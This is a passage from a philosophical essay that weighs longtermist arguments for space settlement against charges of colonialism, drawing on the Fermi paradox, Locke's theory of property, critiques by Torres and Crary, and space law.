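Zubrin replies that Earth and Mars have been contaminating each other naturally for billions of years. About 500 kilograms of Martian rock land on Earth every year, some of it never heated enough to kill microbes, and rocks from Earth have travelled the other way. He also claims that an ethics that protects microbes would forbid antibiotics. The first point is a good answer to people who fear Martian germs on Earth, but it is less reassuring about Mars, where a permanent town would release microbes continuously. The antibiotics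 argument fails because a doctor can kill bacteria to save a patient and still think it would be terrible to wipe out the only life ever found beyond Earth.

Even so, destroying Martian microbes would not be the same wrong as the one done to the Moriori. Microbes have no homes or plans, and nobody can make a treaty with them. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, to extinction. Few people would call that colonialism, though it was a great loss. Life on Mars would still be a strong scientific and environmental reason to delay or restrict settlement there.

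### Might someone else be out there?

Space settlement would resemble colonialism much more closely if other civilisations lived there. Astronomers estimate how many exist using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Using a single plausible guess for each factor often gives a large number, yet nobody has seen any aliens. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

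Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using single guesses for uncertain factors. In their example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, 21 per cent of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few very low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

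They then used ranges based on what scientists know. The range for how easily life begins was by far the widest, spanning at least 200 orders of magnitude. They put the chance that humanity is alone at 52 per cent for the Milky Way and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Accounting for the failure to detect anyone else raises these to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on failed searches of nearby stars, while the high ones also take into account that no other civilisation has settled this part of the galaxy.

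In a later estimate, *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) count humanity's own existence as evidence. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is *n*, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*). Since at least one exists, they reject any value of *n* below 0.051, which would make this chance less than 5 per cent. When they reran the earlier model with this limit, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy fell from 48 to 32 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26 to 2.4 per cent.

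Those figures are less decisive than they look. The 2.4 per cent is the share of the model's results in which the expected number of civilisations is below one, and if that number were exactly one, the chance that anyone else exists would be only 42 per cent. Baak and Snoek also leave out the failure to detect aliens, which would raise the estimated chance that we are alone.

Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their main premise is disputed too. Many scientists think humanity's existence is no evidence of how common life is, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where life began. Baak and Snoek compare it to a long run of heads, which is evidence that a coin is two-headed even after the tosses are over. But the cases differ, because someone would be there to see a coin land tails and nobody would exist to notice that life had failed to start. Estimates for the observable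 universe run from 2.4 to 85 per cent, so nobody should plan on the assumption that humanity is alone or that it has company.

Orbiters and rovers have studied Mars for decades, and no scientist expects to find a civilisation there. But Bostrom's 2003 estimate covers a whole supercluster, his later one covers every star within reach, and nobody has looked closely at more than a tiny fraction of either. If only one star in a billion had inhabitants, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 inhabited systems. Self-copying probes might travel for millions of years to reach other galaxies, and people on Earth could not call them back if they found someone. Distance does limit the problem, since many civilisations could exist too far away for humans ever to meet them. On Arbital's count, a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 × 10^20 stars, roughly 2 per cent of the 2 ×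 10^22 that Baak and Snoek use for the observable universe.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model what happens if some civilisations do expand. They assume that intelligent life needs several very unlikely steps, so its chance of appearing rises steeply with time. With six steps, doubling the time available makes intelligent life 64 times as likely to appear. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. They explain this by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that these civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one of them 200 million to 2 billion years from now. These figures depend on the assumption that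 expanding civilisations exist, which Sandberg and colleagues give reason to doubt.

Bostrom acknowledged in his footnote that others might reach distant regions first, but he treated this as a limit on how much would be left for humanity. In Hanson's model, an expanding civilisation prevents new ones from arising in the space it controls, so humans who settled a galaxy might prevent the existence of peoples who would otherwise have evolved there.

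On a person-affecting view, preventing those peoples from evolving wrongs nobody, since they would never exist. Longtermists who accept Bostrom's argument cannot easily say that, because they count it as a loss when possible lives never begin. They could answer that settlers would fill those worlds with good lives sooner, and in greater numbers, than evolution would. That may be true, but European colonists also argued that they would make better use of the land.

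### Locke's waste and Bostrom's

The English philosopher John Locke gave this argument its classic form in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He held that God gave the world to everyone in common and that a person comes to own part of it by working on it. He called land that nobody had ploughed, planted or grazed "waste". *Locke's American Wasteland*, in The 18th-Century Common, explains that this was a technical term for unclaimed or uncultivated land and that Locke thought England had none left. He saw America as a place where people without property could still find some.

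Locke knew that people lived in America. He wrote of "great Tracts of Ground" that lay waste because they were more than the inhabitants could use. He asked whether a thousand wild acres there gave their "needy and wretched inhabitants" as much as ten cultivated acres in Devon, and thought that an American acre might produce less than a thousandth of the value of an English one. He used this comparison to justify enclosure, arguing that a man who enclosed land and farmed it well added to the common stock of mankind.

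Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument has a similar structure to Locke's, although Bostrom does not cite him. Like Locke, he begins with something held in common, in his case "our great common endowment" of usable energy. He treats leaving it unused as a loss, which he measures by comparing what nature yields with what an advanced society could produce. The closest a critic comes to making this comparison is in an essay on asteroid mining in Society and Space. It argues that the industry's advocates repeat old justifications for enclosing common land when they describe unmined minerals as wasted, but it mentions neither Locke nor Bostrom.

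The differences between Locke's argument and Bostrom's matter at least as much as the similarities. People lived on the land Locke called waste, and he gave their way of life almost no value. Bostrom writes of "empty rooms", and space may well be empty. Starlight is also lost for good once it disperses, while a forest that nobody clears is still there the next year. Most importantly, Locke was explaining how someone acquires a right to land, whereas Bostrom says only that it would be good if the stars supported happy lives, which does not by itself give anyone a right to own anything.

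Locke was writing about rights, so he also set limits. People could take only as much as they could use before it spoiled, and they had to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Bostrom's calculation has no such limits because he was working out what the stars could be worth, not who may take them. That omission does no harm if humanity is alone, but if it isn't, a civilisation that settled every reachable star would leave nothing for anyone else, which Locke would not have allowed even in America.

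## Does a vast future excuse harm now, and who decides?

Even if space is empty, a plan to settle it could harm people on Earth. In December 1830, President Andrew Jackson defended Indian removal by asking Congress what good man would prefer forests "ranged by a few thousand savages" to a republic with "more than 12,000,000 happy people". He compared the fate of the Native nations to "the extinction of one generation to make room for another". Critics fear that longtermists could reason as Jackson did, weighing harm to people now against a far larger number of happy people in the future.

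### Torres's arithmetic

Torres makes this charge in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). In its main example, someone can either lift a billion living people out of extreme poverty or benefit ten billion of the 10^23 people who Bostrom thought could live in the Virgo Supercluster. Torres says a longtermist must choose the ten billion because they outnumber the billion in poverty, even though they are only a tiny fraction (10^-13) of that possible future population.

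The example leaves out how much each of the ten billion would gain and how likely the plan is to work, both of which longtermists consider. It also doesn't address the main disagreement. Torres agrees that people matter equally whenever they live. If ten billion people were certain to exist, and someone could help each of them as much as escaping poverty would, Torres would have little reason to help the billion instead.

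Another of Torres's examples comes closer. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives, because 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and a button that makes this tiny cut in risk, and says they would have to toss a coin.

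Pressing the second button will almost certainly change nothing. If it does make a difference, nearly everyone who benefits will be someone who would otherwise never have been born. So the choice depends on whether a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, and on whether a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a benefit should count for a full hundred-millionth of that benefit. Longtermists themselves are unsure about the second point. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead found that the simplest assumptions behind his argument lead to "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He thought that rejecting fanaticism also conflicts with principles that seem obvious, and he offered no solution.

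### "Mere ripples"

Torres also quotes longtermists who seem callous about real disasters. In the best-known passage, from *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) lists catastrophes including both world wars, smallpox and the Black Death, and writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres points out that these catastrophes include the Holocaust.

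Bostrom was explaining why people handle extinction risks badly. People learned to cope with wars and plagues by living through them and adjusting, which nobody can do with extinction. In the same sentence he calls these events tragic for the people affected. Earlier in the paper he says that a disaster humanity could recover from may still be unacceptable, and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible".

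He was comparing the sizes of disasters, and he did not excuse any of them. But the comparison is doubtful even on his own terms. He writes that none of these events determined humanity's long-term fate, yet two paragraphs later he dates the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, and the United States built that bomb because of the Second World War.

In the same paper, Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. He classes genocide as "local" and "terminal", so by his scheme it is not an existential risk, and adds that "this happened to several Indian nations". He then proposes a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. By that definition, the nineteenth century had an "okay outcome", even though Native nations in the Americas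 lost their land and many of their people.

Bostrom adds that Maxipok is not an absolute principle and that there are other moral aims. He doesn't say how much those aims should count when they conflict with Maxipok, which anyone in the Cherokee's position would need to know.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

Torres's other main piece of evidence is a passage in Beckstead's thesis. Beckstead argues that saving a life has "ripple effects" on later generations, and that these may be larger in rich countries, where people innovate more and workers produce more. He therefore finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres says this supports white supremacy, in the academic sense of a system that preserves the advantages white people gained from colonialism.

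Beckstead says early in the thesis that by "important" he means only how good or bad the consequences are, and he sets aside questions of justice and duty. He did not think people in rich countries matter more in themselves. Other things are also far from equal, since a donor can save a life much more cheaply in a poor country. He acted on this as a graduate student, giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year.

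Torres replies that the theory is at fault, even if the theorist is generous. If a theory implied that people should kill babies, nobody would be reassured to hear that practical considerations happened to rule it out. Torres's objection goes too far, because people do sometimes rank lives by their usefulness to others. Many countries gave the first Covid vaccines to health workers, and few people thought this insulted everyone else.

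But Torres has a better argument from history. Colonial powers took land, labour and wealth from many of the countries that are now poor, so ranking lives by economic productivity can reward the descendants of those who took them. Locke made a similar comparison when he judged American land by how much less it yielded than an English farm. Longtermists also have reason to doubt Beckstead's ranking. Bostrom thinks the greatest risks come from advanced technology, which rich countries mostly develop, so saving lives there could have some harmful long-term effects.

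### Neglecting people and harming them

Critics often conflate two charges, that longtermists neglect people alive today and that they would be willing to harm them. A donor who funds asteroid research instead of malaria nets lets some people die whom she could have saved, while a government that bombs a city to make the distant future safer kills people. Most moral traditions judge the government much more harshly.

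Longtermists give some present suffering a lower priority. Toby Ord estimates the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for advanced AI, and many longtermists direct their money accordingly. They defend this by saying that they are advising people where to give additional money, and that others already spend heavily on climate change. In 2021, longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year, far less than the roughly $60 billion the world spent on ice cream.

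That answer is good while the movement is small, but its leaders hope to persuade everyone. Greaves and MacAskill write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that if society adopted their views, "much of what we prioritise in the world today would change". Critics can fairly ask what would then happen to the global poor.

Neglect and harm are also hard to separate in the case of climate change. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, objects that climate change falls hardest on Indigenous and racialised groups, who are vulnerable because of earlier injustices. When a family in Bangladesh loses its home to the sea, people in rich countries have done more than fail to help, because their emissions helped raise the water. This gives them a reason to treat climate change as a higher priority than its chance of ending humanity would suggest. The same reason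 applies to anyone in a rich country who does little about emissions, longtermist or not.

### Limits on what the future can justify

Crary's more serious charge is that if even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is a massive moral achievement, pursuing it "would justify almost any means". The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström gave an example of where this could lead. Intelligence officers tell the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. They can't find him, but a nuclear attack could kill everyone in Germany, including him.

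If only people now alive count, the attack would save about 8,000 lives on average and kill more than 80 million people. If future people count equally and there will be more than about 10^14 of them, the attack would save more lives on average than it takes. Earth alone could support 10^17 people over the next billion years, so the problem arises even if nobody leaves. People living throughout the Virgo Supercluster for a single century would make the case for the attack a million times stronger. Häggström supports longtermism and meant the example as a warning.

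Bostrom does defend the use of force in one hypothetical case, in which a country insists on developing microscopic machines that could copy themselves and destroy all life. If persuasion failed, he writes, the need to save humanity would override the country's sovereignty. He adds that the force should be no greater than necessary and that compensation might be appropriate. Many people would accept this even without considering future generations, because the machines could kill everyone alive. In Häggström's example, the attack looks worthwhile only because of the future people.

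Some longtermists grant much of the criticism of Bostrom but say that later versions of their view avoid it. They prefer Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which also appeals to obligations to past generations and to the virtues, and does not depend on valuing simulated minds or on minute probabilities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 80 million people now alive, on average, which is worth doing even if unborn people are not counted.

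But larger probabilities make the problem of harm worse. If 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 10^12 lives, more than a hundred times the number now alive. By that arithmetic, almost no harm to living people could outweigh that gain. Longtermists therefore need moral limits that don't depend on adding up lives.

Ord and MacAskill both propose such limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns that high stakes are never a reason to abandon one's integrity, and he has also explained to 80,000 Hours why nobody should be fanatical about a single goal. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights, partly because doing so nearly always turns out badly. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* separates claims about which outcomes are best from claims about what people ought to do. A reader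 can therefore agree that an outcome's value depends mostly on the far future and still think it wrong to bomb Germany.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 brought these limits under public scrutiny. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest funders of longtermist work, and MacAskill had encouraged him when he was a student to earn money to give away. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that a clear-thinking effective altruist should "strongly oppose" the idea that ends justify means. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked how a movement with utilitarian origins could accurately say that. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding his customers. His motives remain disputed, so the case is poor evidence that longtermism causes crime, but it shows that a movement's stated limits may not restrain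 its most powerful members.

MacAskill has also found a difficulty in the limits themselves. Everyday actions have endless unintended effects: a drive to the shops delays other drivers, which may change who dies in an accident years later. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that if causing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, and nearly everything people do eventually causes some harm, then people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think the best response is to accept, in practice, a demanding duty to benefit the long-term future. A critic could worry that this weakens the protection against harm just where longtermists need it. But people can keep the ban on deliberate killing without also banning unforeseeable side effects.

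Torres says Bostrom's qualifications matter very little compared with the priority he gives to existential risk, and that powerful people could act on that priority. Torres also imagines a runaway trolley that will hit nobody if it stays on course but will, through a complicated chain of causes, prevent five people from being born. Diverting it would allow those five to be born but kill one living person. Torres thinks Beckstead would apparently divert it.

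A longtermist who believes in a right not to be killed can refuse to kill people now for the sake of a vast future. But many philosophers who believe in rights also think that preventing a large enough disaster can justify overriding them, and longtermists are concerned with the largest disasters anyone has described. Even if five unborn people can't outweigh one living person, longtermists still have to say whether 10^23 can. MacAskill's and Ord's warnings are sincere and sensible, but they don't settle this.

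Longtermists also reply that a tyrant could use any ideology as an excuse. This is true, but some excuses are harder to expose. People could check O'Sullivan's forecast of the American population of 1945 within a century, but nobody alive today will find out whether a sacrifice made now helped to populate another galaxy.

### Fair warning

One longtermist has raised a problem that would remain even if the plan succeeded and nobody's rights were violated. Most people care about the future only as far as their grandchildren's lifetimes, while longtermists choose to give up some influence over the near future to affect what happens much later. If they manage to lock in some change, the people who live with it may hate it, and will have had no choice about inheriting it.

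Advanced AI could make this more urgent. If it greatly reduces human control over events, people may have only a few years or decades to set the world's course. Those who had no say would then include the planners' friends, relatives and fellow citizens. By 2070, longtermists might have affected everyone else's lives far more than everyone else had affected theirs.

The author thinks publicity, an obvious remedy, would not be enough. Even if Columbus had told Native leaders that his people intended to subjugate theirs, given them a few rifles to copy, warned them about smallpox and left them alone for 200 years, the conquest would still have been wrong, because the warning would not have given them any power to refuse.

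The comparison is weaker for distant generations than for people alive now. Native nations had governments that could say no, but nobody can ask people who don't exist yet, and every generation shapes the lives of later ones without their consent. Beckstead's example of a decision with lasting effects is the United States Constitution, which is hard to change and which Americans still live under. The small group of men who wrote it gave no vote on it to enslaved people, women or Native nations. Although the framers could not have consulted future Americans, they could have consulted many more of the people around them, and people planning to settle space can do so too.

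The author thinks longtermists should keep planning, since stopping would leave the future to less scrupulous people, but should let those who come later make as many of the choices as possible. The exceptions are things that seem worth ending for good, such as tuberculosis and factory farming.

### Who gets to settle space?

The "long reflection", which MacAskill and Ord both support, would put this advice into practice. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out its values before any large settlement of space. MacAskill has since used the word "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a good future but is not itself the goal.

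By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a long reflection lasting a million years would lose very little of the future's value. Enforcing it would be harder, because one group that launched self-copying probes early could decide the matter for everyone. Somebody would need the power to stop every launch on Earth, and people would have to trust whoever held it. Torres calls the long reflection one of the silliest ideas in the field. It would answer the objection that a few enthusiasts might make an irreversible choice for everyone, provided that people outside the movement had a real say. But it would not help anyone whom longtermists neglect in the meantime.

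Some longtermists now think there may be little time to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes space governance among the problems that AI could soon make urgent. If AI speeds up industry enough, whoever first takes the solar system's resources could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

Existing law only partly prevents this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it has no rule on who owns extracted material. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that the country does not thereby claim sovereignty over the place they came from.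 Supporters compare this to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea.

The principle resembles Locke's, but the American law lacks his condition that people leave "enough, and as good" for others. A United Nations working group is drafting principles on space resources and is due to finish in 2027. Rules for sharing what miners take would meet part of the critics' objection, especially if poorer countries helped to write them.

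American history gives critics a reason to doubt that such rules would last. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux and promised to take no more of their land unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Six years later, prospectors found gold in the hills. Congress took the hills in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty even more easily, by giving a year's notice.

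The treaty is also an agreement between states, and states negotiate the United Nations principles. The Navajo Nation is not a member of the United Nations, and when it objected to human remains on the Moon, it had to ask the American government for help.
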